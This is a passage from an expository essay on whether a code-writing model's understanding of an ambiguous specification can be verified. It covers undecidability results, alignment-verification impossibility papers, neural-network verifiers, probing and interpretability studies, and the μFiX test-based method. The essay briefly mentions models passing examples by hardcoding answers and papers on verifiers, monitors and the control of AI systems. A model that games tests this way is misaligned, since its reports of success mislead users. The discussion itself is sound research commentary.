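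A check meant to pass exactly the correct drop-all programs is a filter of this kind. By Rice's theorem the set of wrong programs is undecidable, so no exact filter exists. This holds even if the model can't write every text, as long as it can write every program of the form of `t`, for any M and w. Amer and colleagues also prove that every filter that blocks all forbidden outputs must block infinitely many permitted ones. The same is true of sound checks of programs (Section 2).

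Limiting the program's length removes the undecidability, but only in the technical sense that Section 2 described for a single program. A finite list of correct verdicts exists, but that doesn't mean anyone can write it. The list would have to include a verdict on the Goldbach program, which fits in a few lines. Running a model on every possible prompt would not produce the list, because it would yield programs without showing which are correct.

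Limits on the inputs and the running time are more useful. A computer can run a program for up to a million steps on each of the 111,111 lists of at most five digits to decide whether it answers them all correctly within that limit. A user can also check answers as the program produces them. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees every action of a running program and can stop the program can exactly enforce a rule if a computer can decide which sequences of actions break that rule. If the program removes duplicates, a few lines of code can compare each result with the original list before anyone uses it. This protects the user from wrong results but doesn't determine whether the program would ever produce one.

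### Internal understanding and unclear requests

Rice's theorem covers only behavioural properties. Internal understanding is not one of them, because two systems can write identical code even if only one of them represents the intended reading. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether internal understanding is decidable. Some non-behavioural properties are decidable, such as whether the description of a machine has at most 100 states, which a computer can decide by counting (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*). Others are undecidable, such as whether a program ever reaches a particular line.

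Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that controlling an intelligent machine is impossible in general because it would require solving the halting problem. Fox (2024) raises a related objection in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, arguing that Rice's theorem can't settle in general whether machines have traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral. This defeats a general proof of impossibility but doesn't provide a method for recognising the traits.

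Given a sufficiently precise definition of internal understanding, a computer could in principle decide whether a finite network has understood a specification by recording and altering the network's activity on each of the finitely many prompts. However, there is no agreed definition of which activity counts as representing a reading of the specification.

Rice's theorem also requires a definite property, and an ambiguous request does not define one. Amer and colleagues likewise note that a policy becomes a well-defined set only once someone specifies it.

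As Section 1 explained, the model and the words of the request don't show whether keep-one code is what the user wanted, so any check needs more information about the user's intent. This problem is separate from undecidability. It would remain with unlimited time and memory, and even for a tiny model with only ten possible prompts.

The timing of that information also matters, because a user who settles on a reading after seeing the code can judge the model right or wrong at will. Großmann similarly warns that people who reconstruct an intention only after they know the outcome can describe almost any harmful consequence as unintended.

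### Impossibility claims about AI alignment

Several papers apply Rice's theorem to alignment, roughly the property that an AI system behaves as people intend. Melo and colleagues assume that a program can check whether any single output is acceptable. They then consider a verifier that decides, for every AI system, whether all its outputs would pass this check. A system could be built to run the verifier on its own code and do the opposite of what the verifier predicts, so no such verifier exists. They recommend building AI systems from components with proven properties, since the result only rules out a verifier that works for every system.

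The adversarial system has to contain the verifier, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, so it must be at least as large. A verifier can be much larger than the language model it checks, in which case this contradiction does not arise. Melo and colleagues respond that verifying a finite computer this way takes a much bigger computer, which would itself need verifying. This is a serious practical difficulty, but it does not make the problem undecidable.

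Gumbau Mezquita accepts that questions about one fixed finite system are decidable, though intractable in the worst case, but argues that a general AI that rewrites itself needs a guarantee for whatever it may become. The argument uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no method can eventually confirm every statement that holds in all finite structures. This is a reason to doubt that anyone can certify self-modifying systems in advance, but it does not affect a check of one released model whose weights stay the same.

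*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) considers an AI that checks other programs. Its main argument uses a program that queries the AI about whether the program itself has some property. If the AI answers yes, the program behaves as if it lacked the property, and otherwise it behaves as if it had it. If the AI is never wrong, the program must therefore have the property, but the AI can't say so. This limits what an AI can verify and leaves open what people can verify about the AI.

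Agarwal's argument is closer to the problem of checking a language model. Agarwal argues that no verification procedure for alignment can be sound, complete and tractable at once, although any two are possible. A procedure that always answers "aligned" is complete and tractable but not sound. Some solvers for neural networks are sound and complete but may take exponential time. Faster methods can be sound if they leave some good systems uncertified.

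Agarwal supports the trilemma with Rice's theorem for Turing-complete architectures and the NP-completeness result for ReLU networks. Agarwal notes that deployed language models are not Turing-complete in the sense that Rice's theorem requires, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision. For these models, the argument therefore depends on computational difficulty and the assumption that P and NP differ.

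Agarwal also describes a "statistical barrier" that would remain even if P and NP were equal. A tractable verifier can run a system on only finitely many inputs. If two systems agree on all of those inputs but differ elsewhere, the verifier has to give both the same verdict. Agarwal's example is a system with one parameter, θ, between 0 and 1. Given a number x in the same range, it outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only when x is greater than 0.04 and at most 0.06, so a verifier that tries only other inputs can't tell them apart.

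This reasoning works for a verifier that can only run the system. But Agarwal defines a verification procedure as one that receives the system itself, and the proof considers only the inputs that the procedure tries. A verifier that reads the parameter can compare θ with 0.05. This check takes one step and is correct for every value of θ, so it is sound, complete and tractable for Agarwal's own example of the barrier. Even a verifier that can't see θ could try x = 0.05, which gives 1 for the aligned system and 0 for the misaligned one. In the general proof, Agarwal avoids this kind of test by placing the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems in a gap between the verifier's inputs, although someone checking for alignment would normally know where the boundary is.

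The solvers that Agarwal calls sound and complete rely on the same possibility. They can certify a network for infinitely many inputs because they reason about its weights, much as a person can prove that a program removes duplicates from every list. The statistical barrier is therefore a limit on black-box testing. The trilemma still holds for ReLU networks if P and NP differ, because the NP-completeness result is enough to prove it.

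Agarwal also reports an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units, trained to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A form of interval analysis certified up to 49% of the region but was inconclusive for areas of 64% or more. This illustrates the imprecision of interval analysis, not a limit on every method. Each unit switches on or off along a straight line in the input space, and 32 lines divide a square into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so an exact check would be easy. The network may not have the property everywhere, since Agarwal reports an accuracy of 95% on a grid of points. If it doesn't, no sound method could certify the whole region.

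### Learning meaning is a different problem

Another mathematical result about understanding concerns what a system can learn from text. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) considers a learner that can check whether two expressions in a programming language have the same value in a given context. It proves that if each expression has the same value in every context where it is valid, the learner can work out which expressions are equivalent.

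This can fail if values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages in which one expression is true when a number n is smaller than a hidden number M, which may be infinite. No finite set of questions is guaranteed to determine M. If a learner asks about values of n up to 1,000 and the expression is true every time, M could still be 1,001 or infinite, which would give different answers for larger values of n.

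The learner fails because it lacks evidence about M. An examiner who knows M could expose a mistake with one well-chosen question, so the result does not rule out checking what the learner has understood. Merrill and colleagues also make no strong claims about how their results transfer to natural language.

### The form of the claim that survives

Tian and colleagues' conclusion is too strong for a deployed model with a limited context window. Any decidable property of its answers to all possible prompts can in principle be checked, even if no one can interpret the model. The defensible claim is that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can certify every such model for every property that is easy to check on a single answer.

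An undecidability claim still holds for the code. Once someone has fixed a reading of the specification, such as drop-all, no decision procedure can tell for every program, whatever its length, whether it is correct. This limit doesn't depend on how a language model works, and it also applies to code that people write.

If a request is ambiguous and nobody has specified which reading is intended, the model and the wording of the request may not contain enough information for a correct verdict, regardless of computing power. A user can still often settle a particular case by confirming which reading they meant and having someone prove the program correct for that reading.

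## Can the model's weights and activations show what it has understood?

Nobody can run a language model on every prompt, but anyone who downloads an open model can read all its weights and record its activations, the numbers the network computes from the weights and a particular prompt. If a user could tell from the weights and activations which reading of the specification the model had adopted, they could spot a misreading before running any code.

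Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly, because each neuron does simple arithmetic, but don't know why this arithmetic produces the behaviour they see. In the program that goes through a list and adds each new number to the result, a reader can point to the line that skips repeats, but nobody can yet point to the weights or activations that make a network keep one copy of a repeated number rather than drop every copy. Research might eventually show what the weights and activations mean, so how uninterpretable a model is depends on the current state of knowledge.

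### Propagating bounds through a network

A network verifier applies abstract interpretation (Section 2) to the network's arithmetic, which does not require anyone to know what the numbers mean. Starting from a range of possible inputs, it calculates bounds on the values in the first layer, uses these to bound the second layer, and continues to the output. The property it checks is usually robustness, which means that no sufficiently small change to the input changes the network's answer.

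For example, a network might have one input x and two neurons. The first neuron computes ReLU(x) and the second ReLU(x - 1). The output y is the first value minus the second, and the answer is "yes" if y is positive. When x is 2, the neurons give 2 and 1, so y is 1 and the answer is "yes".

Suppose x may change by up to 0.25 in either direction. The first neuron's value is then between 1.75 and 2.25, and the second's is between 0.75 and 1.25. So y is at least 1.75 - 1.25 = 0.5, and the verifier certifies that the answer stays the same. If x may change by up to 0.75, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 1.25 - 1.75 = -0.5, so the verifier can't certify the answer. This is a false alarm, because the two neurons rise and fall together and y is always 1.

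Better verifiers avoid this by bounding each neuron with a linear formula in x. Here the formulas are x and x - 1, and subtracting them gives exactly 1. If x may change by up to 1.5, the second neuron outputs 0 for part of the range. Its graph then has a bend, so the verifier encloses it between two lines. The upper line, 5/6 × (x - 0.5), joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower line is x - 1. Subtracting the upper line from x shows that y is at least 0.5.

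| Largest change in x | Interval bounds on y | Linear bounds on y | Actual values of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | -0.5 to 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | -2 to 3.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |

The linear bounds are exact for this tiny network, but in larger networks they are usually too wide, and the error grows with each layer.

Transformers are harder to verify because attention layers multiply activations by one another. If two activations q and k are both between 0 and 2, their product is at most 2q and also at most 2k. Which bound is tighter depends on the values. When q is 2 and k is 0.5, the bounds are 4 and 1, and the product is 1. Always taking the smaller bound would be more precise, but the result would no longer be linear, and the number of cases would grow exponentially through the layers. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers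 through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, instead use a weighted average of the two bounds. Any such average is also a valid bound, so an optimiser can adjust the weighting until the tool certifies the property or runs out of attempts.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten transformers that classify the sentiment of a text, with one to six layers each. In each of 1,400 tasks, they measured how far the numbers representing one word could move before the tool stopped certifying the answer. For six-layer models, this distance was up to 3.6 times the distance with the best earlier tool. The sentiment models are far smaller than the models that write programs. Even Qwen3-4B, a small language model by current standards, has 36 layers and represents each token with 2,560 numbers, compared with at most 512 in the sentiment models.

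A robustness certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. The tool checks whether the model keeps its original answer when the input is changed, so it can certify a text that the model has misclassified. The sentiment models were wrong on about 8% to 19% of texts.

Verifying understanding would be hard even if size were no obstacle, because the tool needs one formula for the permitted inputs and another for the acceptable outputs. For the duplicates request, the first formula would have to cover every wording that expresses the same intent. These wordings can't be identified by how close they are to the original, since changing "once" to "twice" can alter a request completely, and two paraphrases may have hardly a word in common. The second formula would have to either recognise correct drop-all programs, which no procedure can do in general (Section 3), or describe the activations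 that represent the drop-all reading, which nobody knows how to do.

### Reading program meaning from activations

Researchers use probing to look for such a description by experiment. They record a model's activations on many examples, label each example with a property, and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about the property.

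In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) used probes to test whether a model that had seen only text could represent what programs do. The programs control a robot on an eight-by-eight grid. Five commands move the robot forward, turn it left or right, and make it put down or pick up a marker. Each specification consists of five pairs of grids, each showing the grid before and after the program runs.

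A transformer with 350 million parameters was trained on 500,000 such specifications, each followed by a program that satisfied it. The training text never included the grid's state partway through a run. After training, the model wrote a program that fitted all five pairs for 92.4% of 10,000 test specifications.

The probes used the model's activations to predict where the robot would be after the commands written so far, which way it would face, and whether an obstacle would block it. The simplest probe, a linear classifier, scored 63.2% on average, and a small neural network with two hidden layers scored 82.3%. In the second half of training, these scores rose closely with the share of the model's programs that were correct.

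Jin and Rinard also report, on weaker evidence, that the activations encode information about commands the model has not yet written. The best probe predicted the robot's state two commands ahead with 77.3% accuracy, but someone who knew the current state and guessed that it would not change would score 75.6%. One command ahead, the same guess would score 83.9%, higher than the probe's 79.2%.

The main result is also open to the objection that the activations might contain only a record of the starting grid and the commands, and the probe, which saw the correct positions in training, might have learned to work out the rest. The probe's accuracy would then come from its own interpretation of the programs, and the model might not understand them. A common control, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, is to train a probe on random labels and see how well it learns them. But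 random labels would also destroy the structure of the programs, so this control can't test the objection.

Jin and Rinard instead changed what the commands mean. In one version, "turn left" and "turn right" swapped meanings. In another, every command got a new meaning, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward and "move" turned it left. They kept the model and its activations the same, recalculated the robot's path under the new meanings, and trained new probes to predict it. If the activations held only a list of commands, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the original ones.

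| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The new probes did worse in every case, which is good evidence that the activations contain more than a list of commands. But the strongest probe still scored 76.1% with all the commands changed, so the original 82.3% overstates how much the model itself represents. The small drop after swapping left and right is less informative, because the new path is often a mirror image of the old one and a probe could convert one into the other.

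Even a perfect result here would be about what the program means, not what the request means. A model can accurately track what its keep-one code does even though the user wants drop-all code.

### Predicting whether code will be correct

A more direct approach is to train a probe to predict whether the model's code will pass its tests. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) did this for Qwen3-4B on 444 programming tasks, 40% of which the model solved at the first attempt. The probe used only the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Given one task the model went on to solve and one it failed, the probe scored the solved task higher 88% of the time.

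Long prompts often describe hard tasks, and prompt length alone gave the right order 66% of the time. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations, the probe still gave the right order 84% of the time. So the activations contain information about the model's chances of success that length doesn't explain, but that information could be about the task's difficulty. A probe that detects hard tasks would do well even if it couldn't distinguish a model that has misread a request from one that has read it correctly and will make a coding mistake.

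Comparing programs for the same task removes this problem. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) describes a task to add the odd numbers at even positions in a list. One model wrote a program that looks at the odd positions instead. In an earlier study, a score based on a model's activations ranked the correct program above this one without either program being run, but the model's stated confidence did not rank the correct program higher.

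One way to calculate such a score is to average a model's activations on correct programs and subtract its average on incorrect ones. This gives a direction in the space of activations, and a new program scores higher the further its activations lie along that direction. Ribeiro and colleagues used scores of this kind to pick the one correct program out of four. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks that use software libraries, the best method picked correctly 71% to 77% of the time across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 25% for guessing.

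That result used a direction taken from other tasks in the same benchmark. When the direction came from a collection of tasks generated by a language model, the same method succeeded only 16% to 28% of the time, about as good as guessing or worse. On a second benchmark, the best method differed from model to model.

Ribeiro and colleagues suspected that the direction reflected incidental differences, such as variable names, so they made pairs of programs that differed only in one small error, such as a minus sign in place of a plus sign. On BigCodeBench, a direction based on these pairs was good at telling the correct program from the faulty one in similar pairs, but not at choosing among the benchmark's own four programs. A user with a new kind of request therefore can't assume that a score that worked elsewhere will still indicate a correct program.

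Both studies also count code as correct if it passes the benchmark's tests, so a probe trained this way learns the interpretation of each task built into those tests. If the tests required keep-one code, the probe would learn to favour it, whichever version a user wanted.

### Changing an activation and watching the output

A successful probe shows that someone can extract information from the activations. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that it doesn't show that the rest of the model can extract it. Yet Millière and Buckner's definition of a representation (Section 1) requires the system to use the information. To test whether it does, researchers change an activation while the model is running and see whether the output changes as expected.

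For the duplicates request, a researcher could write one prompt that clearly asks for keep-one code and another that clearly asks for drop-all code. The researcher would record some activations on the second prompt and insert them while the model processes the first. If the model then wrote drop-all code, those activations would be part of what determines its choice. Kenneth Li and colleagues did a similar experiment in 2023 with a transformer trained on records of Othello games. After they edited its internal representation of the board, its next moves fitted the edited position.

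Changing a model's activations to make its code correct has proved harder than using them to detect errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Some components detected incorrect code well, scoring 0.821 on a scale where 1 means no false alarms and no missed errors. But when the researchers pushed the activations towards correctness throughout, they fixed 4.04% of cases and corrupted 14.66%. In the experiments, the model's success also depended on its attention to the test cases in the prompt rather than to the problem description. Correct code may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model has understood the description.

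Successful interventions can also mislead, because a direction may not stand for a concept even if pushing the activations along it produces the matching behaviour. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructed a direction that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on the strength of the push. An experimenter who tried only one strength could easily mislabel it. Hewitt also found two directions that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third.

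The method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) may come closest to revealing how a model has read a specification. It identifies concepts that the model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does so. By measuring and changing these representations, Gurnee and colleagues found reasoning that never appeared in the model's output. If the method detected "remove every repeated number" before the model wrote any code, that would be good evidence of the drop-all reading. Failing to detect it would be much weaker evidence against that reading, because Gurnee and colleagues also found that most of a model's processing is automatic and that the model cannot report it.

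### How opaque are the neurons?

All these methods would be easier to apply if each neuron had a clear meaning, but until recently most researchers thought that few did. In 2023, a project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. Many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated, such as one in an image model that was active for cats' faces and the front ends of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons has to store several unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Sparse autoencoders became popular as a way to separate these concepts.

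Nick Cammarata, who started that project, now thinks researchers misread the evidence. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), his essay on the subject, argues that most neurons that seem to mix concepts began with one concept and expanded to related ones. One neuron, for example, detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, suggest that about 90% of neurons have one main job and 7% have two related jobs, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the numbers depend on what counts as one job.

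Further experiments support parts of it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the essay's technical companion, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Using these descriptions, a second model could tell a passage that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that tracing how a model produces an answer takes no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder components.

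Anthropic published similar results in November 2026. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

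Other researchers are less optimistic. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts thinks that Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

Clear neurons might also be too numerous to follow. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in most of their model and found that its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on the rise in error to 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons for each token, and the largest about 286,000.

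Tian and colleagues' premise that language models are uninterpretable is therefore weaker than it was in 2023, at least for single neurons. But labels for neurons don't yet show how a model has interpreted a specification. A neuron for repeated numbers would probably be active whether the model was about to keep one copy or drop them all. The difference would lie in how thousands of neurons act together, and researchers are still far from a full account of that. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully understanding models' mechanisms to work that can improve safety within about 18 months.

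### Turning an explanation into a proof

For very small networks, researchers have explained the mechanism well enough to use it in proofs about the network's performance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had a single attention layer and about 8,300 weights, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

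The networks all used roughly the same method. The attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, so the largest gets most of the weight, and the layer then copies that number. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

Without this explanation, one can prove how accurate a network is by running it on all 64<sup>4</sup> (about 17 million) possible inputs, which takes about 2<sup>47</sup> arithmetic operations. With the explanation, one can analyze the network's parts separately and cover many inputs at once by assuming the worst about the details left out. One such proof takes 2<sup>25</sup> operations, about four million times fewer, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. A shorter proof takes 2<sup>21</sup> operations but guarantees only 70.2%.

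The guarantees are weaker because the explanation is incomplete. It leaves out small numbers in each part of the network that look like noise. A proof has to cover the worst case, in which these numbers combine in the most harmful way, even if they nearly cancel out in reality. One of the short proofs treated this noise more crudely and guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003% for the same networks. Gross and colleagues see this as a key obstacle to proofs about larger models, because the worst-case error can grow quickly as the noise passes through more parts.

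*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that more faithful explanations lead to tighter bounds and shorter proofs, so the strength of the guarantee also measures how faithful the explanation is. Compact proofs are a stricter test than a probe or a plausible label for a neuron because anything the explanation leaves out weakens the guarantee.

The method can in principle cover any aspect of performance that someone can specify formally. Finding the largest of four numbers is easy to specify formally. For the duplicates request, someone would first have to write a formal specification that matches the user's intent.

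## What does running the model's code on test cases show?

A user who can't write a formal specification can usually still give an example, such as "[1,2,3,2,4] should become [1,3,4]". One example can settle a point that the wording of the request leaves open. A computer can run the model's program on the example's input and compare the output with the expected result, without anyone interpreting the model's activations. Tian and colleagues, who had concluded that no decision procedure can check a model's understanding, built a method around such examples called μFiX, short for "misunderstanding fixing".

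### How μFiX works

Tian and colleagues illustrate the method with problem 84 from HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten programming problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The problem asks for the sum of a number's digits in binary. The intended program adds up the decimal digits of the number N and writes the sum in binary. For N = 1000 the answer is 1, because 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1. But a reader could convert N to binary first and then add up the digits. In binary, 1000 is 1111101000, which has six ones, so the answer would be 110, which is six in binary.

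μFiX first prompts the model to explain how the input in each example leads to the expected output. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, gave a wrong explanation of problem 84 that still ended with the right answer, because the specification had already given the answer away. μFiX therefore hides the expected output and has the model work it out again from the explanation. An explanation that counts the ones in N leads to 110 instead of 1, and the mismatch exposes the misreading. The next prompt tells the model that its explanation is incorrect and asks for a better one. By default, μFiX does this only once.

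The model then writes a program from the specification and the explanation, and μFiX runs the program on the examples. If the program fails, the model describes in ordinary language what the program does. Tian and colleagues treat this summary as an estimate of how the model actually understood the specification when writing the program. The model compares the summary with its earlier explanation, rewrites the explanation to reduce the difference between them, and tries again. For problem 84, the summary mentioned digits, binary and a sum but did not relate them correctly. The new explanation included the calculation 1 + 0 + 0 + 0, and GPT-3.5 then wrote a correct program.

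### Tests that separate readings

A test separates two readings of a specification if they require different outputs for its input. N = 1000 separates the intended reading of problem 84 from the count-the-ones reading, but N = 20 does not. The decimal digits of 20 add up to 2, and its binary form, 10100, also has two ones, so both readings give 10, which is 2 in binary. For N = 21, both readings give 11. A model that counts the ones would pass the tests for 20 and 21, and its explanation would also pass μFiX's hidden-output check.

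These two readings give different results for most numbers. OEIS's *A325483*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists the numbers whose decimal digits add up to no more than their binary digits. Of the 44 below 1,000, only 18 have equal sums. A tester who picks a number from 0 to 999 at random therefore has a 98.2% chance of telling the readings apart.

A test that exposes one error can still miss others, as a few numbers show:

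| N | Intended answer | Program counts the ones in binary N | Program writes the sum in decimal | Program skips the last digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 21 | 11 | 11 | 3 | 10 |
| 147 | 1100 | 100 | 12 | 101 |

A program that never converts the sum to binary passes the test with N = 1000, because the digits sum to 1, which is written the same way in decimal and binary. A model that understands the problem might still write the program that skips the last digit, by ending a loop one step too early. That program also passes with N = 1000, because the last digit is 0, but it fails with N = 21. Of these four numbers, only 147 makes all three wrong programs fail.

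Someone has to think of a misreading before they can deliberately choose a test that separates it from the intended reading. They can then write a program for each reading and search for an input on which the outputs differ. Someone who knows the intent also has to supply the correct output for that input.

The examples that come with a request may not distinguish between the readings that matter. *BeSpec* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a contest problem about erasing numbers from a list. A player may erase the number in position i if it is not divisible by i + 1, and the program has to decide whether the player can erase the whole list. The problem does not state whether the remaining numbers move up after each erasure. For two of its examples, [1,2,3] and [7,7], the answer is yes under either reading, because the player can erase every number from its original position.

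The list [1,3] does separate the readings. The player can erase the 1, which is not divisible by 2. If the 3 then moves up to position 1, the player can erase it too. If it stays in position 2, the player cannot erase it, because 3 is divisible by 3.

### Results on GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-Coder

Tian and colleagues compared μFiX with 15 other ways of prompting GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, two models that are now far behind the best. They counted a problem as solved if the program passed all of the benchmark's evaluation tests, which μFiX did not use. With μFiX, GPT-3.5 solved 148 of the 164 HumanEval problems (90.24%), compared with 73.78% when it wrote code directly from the specification. The best of the other methods overall, which has the model plan the code in a structured way and then repair it using error messages, reached 81.71% on HumanEval, and another method reached 82.32%. DeepSeek-Coder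 solved 83.54% with μFiX and 80.49% with the best of the other methods.

Much of the gain on GPT-3.5 depended on checking and correcting the explanation before writing code. Without this step, the score fell to 81.10%, about the same as the scores of the best competing methods.

μFiX also solved more problems when it had more examples from each specification, rising from 82.32% with one example to 85.37% with two and 90.24% with all of them. This would be expected if each extra example rules out more misreadings. But μFiX also has the model reason through the examples, so extra examples could improve the code even if the check never caught a misreading.

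A further experiment supports this second explanation. Tian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write three examples for each specification, as would be necessary if the user supplied none. μFiX still solved 86% of the problems. Examples that the model invents contain no new information about what the user wants, so much of the improvement over plain prompting must come from something else.

### Are the added tests right?

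The scores also depend on the tests used to calculate them. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) introduced APPS, a benchmark of 10,000 programming problems, and called its more than 130,000 tests a "gold-standard metric". On a sample of 300 of these problems, GPT-3.5 with μFiX solved 107 (35.67%) according to the original tests, but only 31 (10.33%) according to APPS-ET, a larger test suite for the same problems. Its lead over the best rival shrank from 32 problems to 5.

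One explanation is that most of the programs contained errors the original tests missed. Another is that some of the added tests are wrong. To build the larger suite, *CodeScore* (2023) inferred each problem's input type from the existing tests, generated many inputs of that type, and recorded a reference program's outputs for them as the right answers. This raised the average number of tests per problem from 13 to 181.

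Tests made in this way can be wrong even if the reference program is correct, because a generated input may not have the form that the specification guarantees. *VeriScale* (2026) describes a method that screens out such inputs. For a function that converts a list of binary digits into a number, the method rejects [1,2,1], because 2 is not a binary digit. Without this screening, a reference program might return 1 × 4 + 2 × 2 + 1 = 9, and a correct program that rejected the input would fail the test. Checking only that the input is a list of integers would not prevent this, since [1,2,1] is one.

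A problem may also have several acceptable answers, as when a user wants one copy of each number in any order. A test that records only the reference program's answer rejects the others, so it is too strong. Some problems have no correct reference program to run. *GenX* (2024) removed problems from its version of the APPS test set because they had no valid solution.

Even rare errors of this kind matter, because a program has to pass every test to count as correct. If each of 181 tests had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a correct program would pass them all only about 16% of the time.

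Results from a newer model make it more likely that wrong tests explain part of the fall. With Xu and colleagues' BeSpec method, GPT-5-mini solved 88.0% of 300 APPS problems under the original tests but 37.3% under the larger suite, although its programs passed 75.5% of the larger suite's tests on average. On CodeContests, another set of competition problems, about 190 extra tests per problem lowered its score only from 78.8% to 72.1%. But the original APPS tests may simply have been much weaker than those of CodeContests. Finding out would require checking the failed tests against the specifications.

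### What a failure can mean

If the expected output is right and the program gives a different one, the program is wrong. In the behavioural sense from Section 1, the model has not understood the request. But as Xu and colleagues point out, a failed example alone does not show whether the model misread the request or made a coding mistake.

A wrong output can suggest what went wrong. If a program for problem 84 returns 110 for N = 1000 and 100 for N = 147, counting the ones in N's binary form explains both answers. If it returns 1 and 101, a loop that skips the last decimal digit is a better explanation.

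Without such clues, the likely cause of a failure depends on how hard the program is to write. Suppose a model reads problem 84 correctly 70% of the time and otherwise counts the ones. Suppose also that any coding mistake makes the program fail on N = 1000. If the model makes coding mistakes 10% of the time, it reads the problem correctly but fails in 7% of cases, and misreads it and fails in 30%. The chance that a failing model read the problem correctly is therefore 7/37, or 19%. If it makes coding mistakes 70% of the time, the chance is 62%.

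Many benchmark problems are of the harder kind. Xu and colleagues tried to clarify the specifications of competition problems with three methods, including their own, and then examined 3,651 failures that remained. A language model acting as judge attributed only 276 of them, about 8%, to something missing or wrong in the clarified specification. Most of the other programs crashed, ran too slowly or used a wrong algorithm, even though the specification stated what they had to do. A person who labelled 100 of the failures agreed with the judge on 80.

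The 8% may understate how often misreading caused the failure. If the clarified specification was correct but the program computed something else, the judge counted this as a failure to follow the specification, but the model may have misread its own text. Misreadings would probably also cause a larger share of the failures on a task as easy to code as removing duplicates.

μFiX's summary of the program doesn't reliably distinguish the two causes. An accurate summary of the program that skips a digit would describe a sum without the last digit. μFiX would treat this as a misunderstanding, although the model may have intended to include every digit.

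### What a pass can mean

A pass may mean that the model read the specification correctly and wrote correct code, or that it misread the specification in a way that makes no difference on that test. In the example above, where the model reads problem 84 correctly 70% of the time, both readings give the same output for N = 20, so a pass leaves the figure at 70% if the model codes both equally well. A pass on N = 1000 rules out the count-the-ones reading, unless a coding mistake happens to produce the right answer.

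A model can also pass an example by fitting its code to that example, such as by adding a line that returns 1 whenever N is 1000, without calculating anything. This risk is greater when a method keeps changing the program until the examples pass, because the examples then help to select the program and are weaker evidence that it is right. Benchmarks therefore need separate tests for the final score. Tian and Chen (2025), two of μFiX's developers, used three of the evaluation tests for each APPS problem as examples in their follow-up paper, *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation*, and excluded those tests from the final score.

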